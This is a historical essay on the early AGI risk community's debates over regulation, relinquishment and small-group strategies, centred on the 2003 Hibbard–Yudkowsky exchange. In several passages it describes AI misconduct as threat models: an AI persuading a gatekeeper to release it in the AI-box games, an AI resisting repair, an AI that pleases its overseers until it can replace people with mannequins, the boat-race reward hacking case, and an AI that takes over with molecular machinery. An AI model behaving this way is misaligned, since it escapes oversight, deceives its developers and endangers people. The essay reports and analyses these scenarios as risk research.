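# Coordinated Strategy or Open Debate: How the Early AGI Risk Community Argued over Influencing AI Developers

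## Who the early AGI risk community was and what it was arguing about

The AGI risk community was a loose group of people who, from about 2000, treated artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a possible cause of human extinction. Most of them met through mailing lists and blogs. AGI means AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can do. Nobody had built such a system, and researchers who hoped to build one often kept quiet about it. Members of the community disagreed over whether to settle on common tactics or keep arguing in public, and over how people who didn't build AI could influence those who did.

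### Mailing lists, institutes and blogs

The community grew out of the Extropians list, an email discussion group for people who expected technology to free humans from ageing, scarcity and most other limits. The Extropy Institute ran the list from the early 1990s. One of the institute's founders recalled in the Roots of Progress newsletter that two graduate students with no money had started it. *The Subculture*, a history of the movement, puts the Extropians of about 1990 at a couple of hundred people, but the list reached many more. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which introduces a searchable archive, counts about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors on the original list over roughly eight years. With the successor list added, the archive now holds about 256,000 messages over 20 years. Its maker's list of notable members, copied from Wikipedia, includes the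 AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI. In September 1998 the novelist Vernor Vinge joined Hanson, Yudkowsky and others on the list to argue about the "singularity", the point at which technology produces minds smarter than human ones. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) records the exchange.

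Yudkowsky wanted less talk, and in April 1999 he opened a smaller mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who hoped to bring about the singularity as fast as possible. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) reported complaints that the Extropians seldom discussed what to do now and that nobody in the discussion had the resources to do it. He vetted every applicant and hoped to attract internet tycoons, science-fiction authors and AI researchers. Members could announce projects and ask for help, but anyone who wanted to debate whether a future was desirable in principle had to do so on the Extropians list. Yet when the Extropians considered an approval procedure for newcomers to their list, Yudkowsky objected in *Re: Extropians Mailing List* that barriers to entry would kill it, because it was mainly useful as a meeting point for futurists. He asked for firmer moderators instead.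 The community was already weighing a working group against an open forum before most of its members feared AGI.

Yudkowsky's next mailing list, SL4, carried its first message in February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale that ranks people by how startling an idea about the future they can consider calmly. Yudkowsky explained in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* that the list favored advanced topics over repeating the basics. Many of the same people used both the SL4 and Extropian chat rooms.

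On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its stated purpose, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Its resources were still small in 2004. That year its new executive director, Emerson (2004), reported in *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* that the team meant to build the world's first AGI had two confirmed members. Donations for March and April came to roughly $9,000, including $7,000 from one supporter, Edwin Evans, and Emerson was seeking $10,000 in matching pledges towards a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched $100,000 of gifts in the winter of 2005–2006, and five years later Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, joined Evans in offering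 to match up to $125,000. In January 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

In 2005 Bostrom gave the subject a place in academia by founding the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the university closed in 2024. Blogs then displaced the mailing lists. Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote much of it. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts there to start LessWrong, a community blog about rationality on which anyone could post and vote. By 2011 LessWrong had roughly a thousand times the traffic of SL4. It also brought recruits to the Singularity Institute. Timelines notes that many of the institute's visiting fellows had first come across the institute on LessWrong.

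Members of the community shared an interest in AGI risk but disagreed about it, and some were trying to build AGI themselves. The most prominent of these was Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur who ran a discussion group called the AGI list. He organised a workshop on AGI in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and a yearly conference from 2008. He told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that his main goal in these efforts was to make it easier to find money and collaborators for his own projects. The Singularity Institute nonetheless made him its director of research in 2007, a post he held until 2010, and gave a grant to OpenCog, his open-source attempt at AGI. Hanson doubted much of what the institute believed and argued with Yudkowsky about it for years.

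### Why belief in a hard takeoff made strategy urgent

Goertzel also chose the field's name. He recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that in about 2002 he was editing a book on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond, and thought his working title, "Real AI", was too provocative. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". People on the mailing lists usually had something more specific in mind, a machine that would improve itself. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, called it "seed AI" and expected it to enhance itself until it could decide what to do next.

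He thought this was a good thing. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, also from 2000, he defined a Singularitarian as someone who considers the creation of greater-than-human intelligence desirable and works towards it. Over the next three years he came to believe that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The Singularity Institute used the term "Friendly AI" for an AGI designed so that its goals stay good for humanity, even after it rewrites its own code. Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in 2011, described the research problem as making sure that the first self-improving machines are friendly to humans and remain so. Goertzel replied that this wording contained many hidden assumptions. He preferred to ask how to raise the odds that the world stays acceptable by human values as AI advances, which also allows for work unrelated to self-improving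 machines.

The assumption that mattered most for strategy was a hard takeoff, a very fast rise of one AI to superhuman ability that leaves society little time to react. The idea descends from the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, as Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* records. Because designing AI is itself intellectual work, a machine slightly better at it than its makers can design a better machine, which can do the same again, and faster. If the first round of improvement takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the last, any number of rounds fits inside two years. But if each round also needs twice as much work as the one before, the two effects cancel and every round takes a year. Much of the dispute over takeoff is about which of these cases is closer to the truth. In *Re: Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (1999) had no doubt that takeoff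 would be fast. He wrote that August that "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic", given a planetary computer network, some seed AI code and a poorly secured nanotechnology laboratory.

Engineers normally learn safety from failure. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and manufacturers change the design. A hard takeoff would leave no chance to do this. An AGI with badly chosen goals would soon outthink the people trying to repair it, and it would have a reason to resist them, since a repair would keep it from reaching those goals. Legislators and rival developers would have almost no time to act between the first convincing evidence of danger and the loss of control. A more careful project started later could not make up for the first one.

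Yudkowsky tried to show that testing an AI in isolation would not avoid the danger. He ran role-plays in which he played an AI confined to a text channel and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. Timelines lists two such games in 2002 and one in 2005, and in all three the gatekeeper released the AI. He kept the transcripts private and later admitted losing two more games, so the games are evidence that talk alone can sometimes persuade a gatekeeper, but very weak evidence of how often.

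People who accepted the premise had to get strategy right before the takeoff, by argument alone. They had good reason to invite criticism while there was still time, because they would have no chance to correct a mistaken plan later. They had equally good reason to stop arguing at some point and act, because a plan agreed after the takeoff would be worthless. The premise itself remained in dispute. At the end of 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it at length on Overcoming Bias. Hanson expected progress to come from many firms and tools that borrow from one another, with no single project leaping far ahead of the rest of the world. If so, society would keep some chance to learn from its mistakes, and settling everything in advance would matter less.

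### What they meant by coordination and by debate

When members called for coordination they could mean any of four things, and these require quite different amounts of agreement.

A common message means that everyone tells outsiders the same thing. Yudkowsky set a rule on his 1999 list that nobody could write a sentence beginning "Singularitarians" followed by an opinion unless at least 80% of members supported that opinion in a vote. The ballot also had to include the option of declaring the subject unfit for a consensus. Members who were outvoted could keep their own opinions, but the view they rejected would be presented as the group's.

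Shared restraint means that all members of a group hold back from some act, such as publishing a design or starting a dangerous project. In 2004, Emerson wrote that the Singularity Institute would not begin a project with major potential for existential risk until it had proof that the net result would be positive for all of humanity. This policy bound only the institute. Restraint becomes shared when others adopt it too, and a single holdout can undo it, a problem philosophers later formalised as the unilateralist's curse.

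In a division of labour, people take on different tasks and know roughly who is doing what. This requires the least agreement. A mathematician and a fundraiser can help each other even if they disagree about when AGI will arrive, and the Singularitarian list existed largely to bring together people with brains and people with money. Joint pressure means that members together press a third party, such as a developer, a funder or a legislature. Some on the lists considered doing this in 2003, when they discussed government regulation of AI. They would need to agree on a target and a demand, but not on their reasons for making it.

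The community also argued over both whether the risk was real and what to do about it. The first question covered whether anyone can build AGI, whether takeoff would be hard, and whether a superintelligence would harm people by default. People can agree on one question and disagree on the other. Two people who both expect a hard takeoff may disagree sharply over whether to alert the public, while a sceptic and a believer may both want more money to go to safety research. A group can also close one question to debate and leave the other open, as Yudkowsky did in 1999 when he barred argument over whether the future was desirable but welcomed proposals for getting there.

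Coordination and debate can coexist. Suppose ten researchers agree that none of them will publish a method for self-improving software until two of the others have read it. All ten keep the agreement, so they are coordinated in the sense of shared restraint. But they also argue on a public blog. Four think a hard takeoff is unlikely, three want governments to license AI laboratories, and the other three think any publicity will only attract reckless programmers. They have no common message and exert no joint pressure on anyone. We can't say whether this group chose coordination or open debate without specifying the kind of coordination and the subject of the debate.

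### The dependence on developers

The community built almost nothing itself. In 2001 the Singularity Institute launched Flare, a programming language meant to help in the creation of AI, and cancelled it in 2003. In 2004 Emerson was still recruiting programmers for an AGI that he said the institute was not yet ready to start building. The institute's interest in OpenCog faded within a few years of the first grant, and in 2013 MIRI announced a turn to mathematical research. One plan was for the members themselves to build a Friendly AGI before anyone else built another kind, if they could find the people and the money. Every other plan required some developer, meaning a person, company or state project trying to build AGI, to do something or refrain from it.

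In the early 2000s it was hard to tell who the developers were. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he did not fully realise until the 2006 workshop how many AI researchers had AGI ambitions, and even AGI projects, that they hid to protect their reputations. Worried outsiders could not privately persuade developers they could not identify. A public warning might reach those developers, but it would also tell ambitious programmers that AGI was possible and important, which was the message Goertzel was spreading to raise funds. The outsiders had no authority over developers and, for most of the decade, very little money to offer them, so they relied mainly on arguments. Goertzel doubted that arguments from philosophers and abstract mathematicians would do much to persuade people who were building things, and he advised MIRI to form connections with researchers in AGI, neuroscience and computer security.

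## 2000–2006: a public movement or a small group of experts

From 2000, members of the community argued about whether to ask governments to use their authority over developers, which the community itself lacked. Those in favour thought governments would act only under public pressure. The Singularity Institute expected legislators to make matters worse, and thought the outcome depended on how well a few researchers understood the problem. The two sides argued this most fully in May 2003, on the SL4 list and Goertzel's AGI list.

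### Joy's call for relinquishment

The most restrictive proposal came from outside the community. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired magazine in 2000. He thought computers might be powerful enough to run an intelligent robot by 2030. He grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms, because the products of all three might copy themselves, and a single accident or attack could then spread without limit. Government laboratories had developed most of the 20th century's weapons of mass destruction, whereas companies were developing these new technologies for profit, and anyone could copy the knowledge behind them.

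Joy considered two other responses. Humanity could colonise space, but most people would stay behind and the emigrants might take the danger with them. It could build defences against each technology, but he judged that these would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. That left relinquishment, his term for limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to stop developing biological weapons. Such weapons take enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so the United States was safer if nobody developed them in the first place. Joy conceded that technologies with so many commercial uses would be much harder to police. Inspectors would need unprecedented access, which would compromise some privacy and trade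 secrets, and scientists would have to adopt an ethical code and blow the whistle on violations.

The precedent is weaker than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly ran a large weapons programme for most of the next two decades. The American decision to give up biological weapons still made sense because the United States had little use for them. But a developer who gives up AGI while a rival continues may lose a great deal.

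The Extropians answered within weeks. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), first published on the Extropy Institute's website, called Joy's ideas unrealistic and accused him of ignoring people who had already thought hard about future technologies. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the Singularity Institute's book-length account of how to design a benevolent AI, Yudkowsky (2001) objected to Joy's use of the word "we", arguing that humanity had never been united enough to decide on relinquishment. At best, he wrote, the United States and most other countries would ban AI while chips kept improving, which would bring AI within reach of defiant states, then smaller factions, and finally a lone programmer. He suggested that advocates of relinquishment first try abolishing nuclear weapons, which have hardly any civilian uses.

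Yudkowsky also thought a failed ban would be worse than none. He argued that more computing power makes AI easier to build, because developers can use brute trial and error in place of understanding, but does not make an AI easier to keep Friendly. A ban that held back careful researchers while computers kept getting faster would therefore raise the danger. He worried that people would prefer a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk, with a 5% chance of facing none, to facing a 20% risk for certain. The first choice ends in catastrophe 85.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.9), more than four times as often as the second. He made up these figures to illustrate an error in reasoning. To show that building AI is the safer choice, he would have needed some estimate of how often a careful project fails.

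He recommended "selective support", which means speeding up the technology one wants to arrive first. Relinquishment and regulation achieve nothing until their supporters have enough political power to impose them, but a handful of people can begin selective support at once. This suited such a small institute. Yudkowsky later classified strategies in general by how many people must cooperate for them to work.

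### Hibbard's case for a public movement

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, agreed that nobody could prevent AGI by banning it, but he disagreed about government. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), which he posted to both mailing lists on 9 May, he accused the institute of ignoring politics.

He argued that superhuman AI would upset existing relations of wealth and power, so the people and institutions that had both would try to steer its arrival in their own favour. They would be able to because the most powerful AIs would run on computers that cost $5 billion, while individual researchers owned computers that cost $5,000. A well-intentioned researcher might well have the decisive idea, but wealthy organisations would obtain it if the researcher published it, sold it or worked for them. A government could also seize it, as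 he said had happened to research on cryptography in the 1970s. The organisation that owned the AI would then choose its values, which would be profit if the owner was a corporation and political and military power if it was a government.

The public usually defends itself against such interests through mass movements and elected governments. Hibbard concluded that only a strong public movement could bring about regulation that would make these organisations build AIs to serve everyone. The regulation would include an agency to monitor AI development. He compared it to the laws that keep companies from selling dangerous cars or polluting rivers. He most feared AIs that could form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people, because only wealthy organisations would operate them.

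In this argument, government is both the regulator and one of the owners that need regulating. Hibbard relied on the movement to make government put its role as regulator first. This would be harder for campaigners for safe AI than for environmental campaigners, who can measure the pollution in a river, because they would have to find out what a military laboratory was doing in secret.

He also thought the institute's own guidelines would help the powerful. They called for an AI that corrects "mistaken" goals and respects "valid" ones, without rigorously defining either word. A corporation could supply definitions that suited it and claim to have followed the guidelines.

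Later that month Hibbard set out three choices for public policy. Governments could prohibit AI, as Joy wanted, but Hibbard argued that people would not give up a technology that kept creating wealth, and outlaws would build it anyway. Governments could leave it unregulated, which he took to be the position of the institute and of most SL4 members. He thought this was both unsafe and politically impossible. Science fiction had prepared people for the danger, and once machines began to surprise them, they would reject unregulated AI just as they would reject unregulated nuclear power. He favored the third choice, regulation, which he called the best of several bad options. He didn't want it immediately, since nobody was close to real machine intelligence and early rules would do more harm than good.

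### Yudkowsky's reply and the six assumptions

Yudkowsky answered the next day that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and the problem is that they may do it by accident. He argued that a corporation that tries to build an AI to maximise its profits will instead get one that does something nobody intended, because giving a mind any stable set of values is extremely hard. He compared a fight over which values the AI should have to a fight over "who gets to commit suicide". Anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values would also know how to give it values that fairly represent humanity, he wrote, and he found it hard to believe that such a person would prefer something "small and mean".

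The argument depends heavily on this last claim, which has little support. Yudkowsky argued that anyone able to build a Friendly AI must deeply understand the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle in which two people who each pursue their own advantage both end up worse off. He concluded that such people will find ways to cooperate. But a person may understand how to cooperate with rivals and still have no reason to share with people who have no power. Engineering skill does not guarantee generosity, and Hibbard's argument was about the engineer's employer anyway.

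Yudkowsky's argument about rules was stronger. He said no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood the subject well enough to write the guidelines themselves. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he had compared this to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code made of cleanly separated parts. A programmer who doesn't understand the idea will write code that only looks modular, and a court won't be able to tell the difference. He had also argued there that a review board would help only if it was more competent than at least one of the leading projects, and that it would impose its mistakes on all the others.

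He then listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's politics required, and rejected them all. Hibbard replied to each on 11 May.

1. AIs are tools that amplify the short-term goals of their users. If so, a government that controls the users controls the AIs. Hibbard denied saying "short-term", because he thought intelligence consists largely in foreseeing the long-term effects of one's actions.
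2. An AI's power is proportional to the computing resources behind it, and everyone can use much the same designs. Regulators then know whom to watch, since the richest owners have the strongest AIs. Hibbard largely accepted this. He expected efficient algorithms to matter too, but thought nobody could keep the essential ones from powerful organisations.
3. There is no self-improving seed AI, no hard takeoff and no "first" AI, and everyone's systems improve at roughly the same rate. Legislators can then learn from early systems and correct their rules. Hibbard protested that his book dealt with how AIs would evolve.
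4. Anyone can make an AI that does anything, because AI morality is an easy problem with reliable solutions that people can understand. A law then only has to name the right values. Hibbard said that he had never called it easy.
5. Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. Without this ability, inspectors cannot enforce a rule about values. Hibbard pointed out that government workers already judge the safety of nuclear power stations.
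6. Owners and the public want some feature of the design set differently, officials can understand that feature, and society loses more from this conflict than it would lose by overruling the more competent builders. Otherwise, Yudkowsky wrote, there is nothing worth voting on. Hibbard replied that an AI built for profit might enrich its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory might kill a great many people.

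Whether a law or better engineering does more for the public can depend on how likely an AI's builders are to keep control of it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an AI is worth 100 to the public if it serves everyone, 50 if it serves its owner, and nothing if its builders lose control of it. If builders keep control 90% of the time, a law that makes the AI serve everyone raises its expected value from 45 to 90, while engineering that raises the chance of control to 99% adds only 4.5. If builders keep control only 2% of the time, the same law raises the expected value from 1 to 2, while engineering that raises the chance of control to 20% adds 9, even if the AI still serves only its owner. Hibbard argued as though control was likely, and Yudkowsky as though it was very unlikely. People who disagreed this much about control would choose different policies even if they had the same political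 values.

Goertzel pointed out on 23 May that the speed of takeoff mattered in the same way. He wrote that careful peer review and government regulation might be relevant if AI developed gradually, and that much of what the institute wrote applied better to a sudden takeoff. He expected something in between, which he did not find reassuring. Hibbard replied that the first intelligent machines were probably decades away and that superintelligence would take years or decades more. He thought a machine would have to connect words and reasoning to sensory experience, which needed much faster computers, and then learn good judgement from long experience, as people do. Hibbard and Yudkowsky each accepted that the other's policy would be reasonable if the other was right about the technology. Hibbard granted that regulation would come too late if the change was too quick for the public to react,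 and Yudkowsky had written on 10 May that powerful programs incapable of rapid self-improvement might well be "ordinary politics".

### A draft law for learning machines

On 26 May Yudkowsky issued a challenge that he said no advocate of regulation had yet met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to improve the chances of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. Three days later Hibbard sent a draft, warning that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement and that professionals would have to refine it.

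The draft covered any machine that can perform at least 10^15 mathematical operations per second and that learns, meaning its responses to inputs change over time. Such a machine could have only one initial value, human happiness. Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the machine would learn to do whatever produced more of it. Hibbard meant the threshold to cover systems significantly more intelligent than humans and to exclude ordinary computing. He cited an existing computing facility that ran at 4 × 10^13 operations per second, a twenty-fifth of the threshold. Owners of large but harmless learning systems could apply for exemptions, and courts would settle disputes.

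He proposed a strict and a less strict way to enforce this. Under the strict version, only a government project modeled on the Manhattan Project could develop learning machines above the threshold. It could run several competing designs, and its huge budget would draw talented people away from illegal work. The National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee reviews of every design. Under the less strict version, the government would also license private projects. Inspectors would join their design teams, much like the embedded evaluators that AI companies promised to admit in 2026, and the designers would have to convince the inspectors that they were complying.

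Hibbard proposed using computer chips to detect illegal projects, since chips are everywhere but few factories make them. Manufacturers could build a check into every chip above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the threshold. The chip would stop working if someone combined it with many others on one large problem without an inspection certificate. Hibbard took this idea from a scheme to build copyright protection into chips, which he opposed. The government could also restrict the most powerful chips to certified computing centres. Police could recruit informers, since an ambitious project involves many people, some of whom take bribes or fall out with colleagues. International treaties would forbid the military use of learning machines above the threshold, and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would coordinate inspections.

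Hibbard then listed ways this might fail. A new technology might let anyone with $100 million buy a computer far above the threshold. Goertzel's AI project, Novamente, might reach human-level intelligence at 10^11 operations per second, a ten-thousandth of the threshold. Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStations and hire some gifted designers. No plan could cover everything, Hibbard wrote, and governments would have to adapt. He also gave a reason for regulation that didn't depend on whether his rules worked. People resist changes that others force on them, he argued, and anyone who respects humanity enough to want AI to be safe for it should also ask for its consent.

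The draft met half of the challenge by naming a threshold, a required value, an inspector and a penalty built into the hardware. Yudkowsky had said that no one had managed that much before. Whether enforcing the draft would improve the odds depended almost entirely on the required value.

### An AI that learns to please

Yudkowsky attacked that value the same day. He argued that an AI with the goal of producing signs of human happiness could do so by drugging everyone, or by filling the world with tiny mechanical mannequins that display those signs. The AI would seem safe during development, because pleasing people would work better until it was strong enough to replace them.

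Hibbard replied that this described a crude machine that reacts to immediate rewards. An intelligent one, he argued, uses a model of the world to predict distant consequences. It would learn that lasting happiness comes from family, food, freedom, friends and worthwhile work, and would act accordingly. He compared this to a baby's love for its mother, which begins with warmth and milk and grows much richer as the child learns about her. Hibbard wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice made him happy, but that he had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

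The reply does not answer the objection. A machine of the kind Hibbard proposed would choose the actions it predicts will earn the most reward over time, as determined by the recognition program. A better model of the world helps it find out what triggers that program. If a smiling mannequin does so as well as a smiling person, a world of mannequins earns more reward, because mannequins need no food and never grow sad. The machine may be able to tell that they are not people, but its values give that fact no weight. Planning further ahead makes the problem worse, because a mannequin smiles for longer than a person does.

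Hibbard (2005) tried a better answer in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*. He argued that Yudkowsky's example assumed a superintelligence worse than ordinary people at telling a human from a doll, and that the institute's own later proposal relied on a system that could recognise human screams. A sufficiently good recognition program would exclude dolls, but its trainers would also have to exclude every other counterfeit, including ones that only a superintelligence could invent, before the machine became powerful enough to exploit them. A simple game-playing program showed the general problem in 2016. OpenAI trained it on the score in a boat race, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course.

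Hibbard was right that the institute had nothing better to put into law. Durant Schoon, another list member, defended its approach to Hibbard on 16 May. The institute wanted an AI that understands why its values are good and can work them out again if they are damaged, and Schoon thought nothing else would help once an AI's intelligence was rising too fast for anyone to control. Hibbard answered that a judgement about which values are good must rest on some value, so the designers would have to put one in at the start. He said the institute was so afraid of choosing the wrong one that it left the choice vague, and that powerful people would make the choice instead. Yudkowsky had good reasons to reject Hibbard's own value, which was precise enough to enforce but probably fatal. But he had already admitted on 10 May that his theory was incomplete and that he was alarmed not to have a full specification.

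### How the assumptions have fared

Hibbard was right about who would build the most capable systems. In 2005 he said Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government were more likely to succeed than the Singularity Institute, and Google did become one of the leading developers. He also predicted a path for researchers with good intentions that is close to the one OpenAI took. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to benefit all of humanity, and in 2019 it took $1 billion from Microsoft because it needed more computing power than donations could buy.

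Hibbard was also mostly right that the important designs would spread. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the type of neural network behind most later language models, and its users improved their results largely by adding data and computing power. Yudkowsky had rejected the idea that everyone would have similar designs and the richest would have the strongest AI. But the same development bore out his warning that people with enough computing power could build AI without understanding it. Developers train these networks but cannot tell from the billions of resulting numbers how a system will behave in a new situation. This undercuts Hibbard's comparison with nuclear power stations, whose inspectors can rely on well-understood physics. Inspectors can test an AI's behavior, but a system like the one in Yudkowsky's mannequin example could pass the tests and then behave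 badly once it no longer had to behave well.

The draft's numbers are now out of date. Hibbard expected chips of about 10^12 operations per second to satisfy home users, but Sony's PlayStation 5, a games console from 2020, is about ten times faster. Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI data centres announced in 2022, performs close to 10^15 operations per second at the low precision common in AI, so one chip nearly reaches the limit Hibbard set for a whole machine. His method of setting a limit by computing speed has lasted better. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required companies to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, a hundred thousand times Hibbard's limit, but it gave no one the power to refuse a licence.

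President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. This counts against Hibbard's forecast that the public would refuse to tolerate unregulated AI once machines became impressive. His technical reasons for expecting slow progress have also held up poorly, because language models learned to converse, write programs and solve mathematical problems mainly from text, with little of the sensory experience he thought necessary. Yet AI did arrive gradually enough for governments to react. Legislators have had years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 to watch these systems improve and write rules for them. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because a very fast takeoff could still follow. But he was wrong to treat AIs short of a takeoff as a separate matter he could leave to ordinary politics, because companies are developing their most powerful systems from those same AIs.

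### The charge of contempt for democracy

Hibbard came to think the dispute was also about who deserves a say. He added a note to his critique accusing the institute of contempt for the democratic process, which he traced to contempt for ordinary people. This attitude reminded him of his debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He wrote that movements that claim to serve humanity while despising actual humans always cause misery when they gain power.

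He cited two messages as evidence. In the first, SL4 participant Samantha Atkins wrote that most Americans believe in demons, cannot find Iraq on a map and barely understand simple algebra, and that the masses didn't deserve Hibbard's faith. Her message supports the charge against her. The other message, from Yudkowsky, is about competence. He wrote that democracy does not make anyone infallible and that Congress is dangerous because it cannot understand how little it knows. He thought Hibbard had just given an example of this by proposing, with the best intentions, a law that would kill everyone.

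Yudkowsky did not want to impose his own preferences on humanity. He had insisted to Hibbard that a Friendly AI must represent the whole species and be able to outgrow the morality of its makers. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he had warned that people with bright ideas should not demand power over others. But his argument about Congress also applies to small groups of experts. They may fail to see how little they know, and voters cannot remove them. The institute's plan gave outsiders no way to stop it if its design contained a fatal mistake.

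In a 2005 critique, Hibbard argued that the plan could not work. By then Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should predict what humanity would collectively want and act on that, and Hibbard read the proposal as advice to ignore politics in the meantime. He thought Friendly AI could then come about only if the institute finished first. If it somehow did, he expected the US government to take over the project and threaten the staff with prison. He cited George Davida, a Milwaukee professor who faced such a threat after applying for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. Hibbard acknowledged that the government later more or less gave up trying to suppress such research, so the example also shows that attempts to take control can fail.

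In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an email to the organisers of a conference at Stanford, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the institute intended to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked, how would anyone enforce its design without government action? The institute's 2004 recruiting drive suggests that it did hope to finish first. Yudkowsky had written in 2001 that a Friendly superintelligence would probably become a kind of operating system for the solar system and prevent anyone from coercing anyone else. He added that the AI would work out for itself whether this was right, so its programmers would not get to decide whether it happened.

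## 2007–2009: how much cooperation a plan needs, and why the community struggled to act together

In 2006 Hibbard asked how the Singularity Institute could enforce its design for AI without help from governments. Yudkowsky answered most fully in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a chapter he drafted that August for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. He sorted plans by how many people must cooperate for them to work, and concluded that a small group had a better chance than a political movement of making the first AI Friendly. But even a small group needs supporters, and in 2009 he complained that the people most likely to support his group were too fond of disagreeing to act together.

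### Unanimous, majority and local strategies

A unanimous strategy fails if a single person or small group refuses to go along with it. Joy's proposal to relinquish dangerous technologies was a strategy of this kind. Yudkowsky thought that halting any technology usually requires unanimity, which he considered impossible to get. Unanimity becomes less likely as the number of developers grows. If 20 developers promise not to build AGI, and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping the promise, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With 100 developers, it is below 1%.

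A majority strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a country's voters or legislators, to act in a certain way, but it can survive some holdouts. Yudkowsky's example was a law that makes researchers report how they keep their AIs Friendly, or penalises those whose AIs do damage. He thought winning such a law takes a movement decades, luck and the whole lives of more than one person, and he warned that history books mostly cover the few movements that succeeded. Laws against murder are useful even though some people break them, because no murderer can kill everybody, but even a successful movement will not protect anyone if one AI can cause a global catastrophe.

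A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to complete a particular task, such as building a Friendly AI. It fails if the task is too hard or the group never gathers enough of them. Yudkowsky wrote that raising $100 million is difficult but vastly easier than bringing about a global political change. His institute was far from achieving either, and the matching gift it had received from Thiel a few years earlier was $100,000.

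Yudkowsky argued that which of these strategies can work depends on the technology, not on what people prefer. A majority strategy is enough if the first AIs are too weak to do catastrophic damage and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect humanity from the rest. But he thought sharp jumps in intelligence were more likely than not, and that they would produce what he called a first-mover effect, in which the outcome depends on the first mind to cross some threshold. The threshold might be the ability to keep improving itself, or control of some very fast way to make things. He imagined an AI that works out how to design proteins, orders them from laboratories by courier, and uses them to build molecular machinery within about a week. It could then stop any rival. Under these conditions, it would be enough for one group to build a Friendly AI before anyone else crossed the threshold, whereas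 a law that most developers obeyed would not protect humanity.

He also described a case in which no strategy would work. If a single AI could destroy humanity despite everything Friendly AIs did to prevent it, and no AI could stop people from building more, then people would eventually build one that did. He was glad that this combination seemed unlikely.

Yudkowsky was not certain that sharp jumps would happen but thought it safer to plan for them. An AI that stays Friendly through a sudden jump should also stay Friendly if it improves slowly, whereas a plan that relies on slow improvement could fail disastrously in a jump. If no jump came, he wrote, the community could switch to making sure that most AIs were Friendly. The technical work would carry over, but the political work would be harder to start late. By his own account, a movement takes decades to build, so a community that waits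 for evidence of slow progress before starting one will probably finish too late. His warning about history books also applies to small projects, since historians neglect the failed ones too.

### If someone else gets there first

Yudkowsky acknowledged that a local strategy, though it requires nobody's help, works only if everybody else is slower. Under a first-mover effect, someone has to build a Friendly AI at the first attempt, before anyone builds another kind of AI to a lower standard. If a careless project builds its AI first, the careful project achieves nothing.

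This makes the local strategy vulnerable to a lone defector as well. If a careful project needs 20 years and each year there is a 5% chance that somebody else crosses the threshold, the chance that the project finishes first is again 0.95^20, or 36%, the same as the chance that 20 developers all keep their promise. The project must also get its design right. If its chance of doing so is one in two, its overall chance of success is 18%. The project does have an advantage over a ban, because it has to stay ahead only until it finishes, while a ban has to hold forever. But a small project also has a lot to gain from any slowdown. If political action halved the yearly risk to 2.5%, its chance of finishing first would rise from 36% to 60%. Yudkowsky, however, classed delay as a difficult majority strategy and put his own effort into the project.

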